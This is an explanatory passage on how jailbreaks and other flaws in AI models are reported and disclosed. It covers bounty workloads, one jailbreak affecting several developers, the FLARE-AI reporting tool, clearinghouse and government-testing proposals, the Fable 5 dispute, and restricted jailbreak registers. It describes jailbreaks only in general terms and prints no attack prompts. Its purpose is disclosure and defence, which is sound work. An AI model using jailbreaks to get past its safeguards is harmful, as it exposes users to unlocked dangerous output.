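Flaw reports take a lot of work to judge. McGregor and colleagues compare judging each of the 200 reports at DEF CON to a small peer review, and the organisers also had to run what amounted to a help desk. They suggest filtering submissions by reporters' past success. That would save time, but it could exclude newcomers, who were a valuable source of discoveries in the software bounties that Maillart and colleagues studied.

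### One jailbreak, several developers

When somebody finds a flaw in OpenSSL, one team can write a fix for all the products that use it. A jailbreak may also work on models from several companies, but those models share no faulty code, so each developer has to make its own fix.

Suppose a jailbreak works equally well on four companies' models, and the finder reports it to only one of them. Even if that company fixes its model completely, the other three remain exposed, and attackers can switch to them. If the finder then publishes the jailbreak because the first company has fixed it, C_pub may be close to zero for that company's model but high for the other three. Bounty agreements make this worse because it is unclear whether they let participants warn other developers.

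Someone who finds a flaw may also not know whom to tell. Many companies sell AI products that run on another company's model, which they can't repair. Piao and colleagues recommend that these companies either forward reports to the model's developer or tell researchers which model they use and where to report flaws in it.

In *AI Needs a Better Way to Report Flaws, So We Built One*, Zhu, Ghosh and Longpre (2026) estimate that reporting one flaw to a dozen organisations could take a day or more. The 12 reporting systems they surveyed collected different information and classified harms in incompatible ways. Their group had earlier argued for legal protection for good-faith researchers and for extending coordinated disclosure from security vulnerabilities to safety problems in general.

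FLARE-AI is a tool for reporting flaws in AI models. The reporter fills in at least six fields, with up to 30 more if relevant, and the tool suggests which developers, coordinators and databases should receive the report. When it launched in July 2026, it could deliver reports to only a few organisations. Even when it works fully, it will save reporters effort but won't oblige anyone to respond.

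Barton-Cooper and Gleave want an independent clearinghouse to grade each jailbreak by a public standard, notify all affected developers at once, set a deadline and publish how long each developer took to repair its model. Telling more companies increases the risk of a leak, and without a deadline, the others would have to stay silent until the slowest had repaired its model. A fixed deadline limits that delay, but publication could then endanger users of any model still vulnerable. The leading developers have already agreed to share such information through an industry body, the Frontier Model Forum, but the public doesn't know how much they use the agreement.

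The dispute over Fable 5 shows why an independent assessment could help. Anthropic called the reported jailbreak narrow and said it had received only "verbal evidence", while the US government stressed that the report came from a highly credible partner. CNAS's *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026) proposes that two US agencies, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation and the National Security Agency (NSA), reproduce each reported jailbreak and test it on other companies' models. They would then judge:

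- how many kinds of request it unlocks
- whether it works in long conversations and on tasks the model carries out by itself
- how dangerous the results are
- how many people could use it

Testing other models would have been especially useful for Fable 5, since Anthropic argued that weaker models could do much the same. But the NSA is an awkward choice because, as an intelligence agency, it may prefer to keep a useful flaw secret. Anthropic has since published a severity scale for cyber jailbreaks with Amazon, Microsoft and Google.

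A shared identifier, like a CVE number, would let developers confirm that they had received and blocked the same jailbreak. Someone would still have to decide when two variants count as the same jailbreak, and a detailed public entry could teach people how to carry out the attack. Maple and colleagues faced a similar problem with their jailbreak benchmark, so they published the general types of attack and the results but shared the prompts, templates and code only with authorised auditors and trusted researchers. A register of jailbreaks could publish each jailbreak's identifier, its severity rating and the date of each developer's repair, and give the full details only to affected developers and to testers who check that the repairs work.
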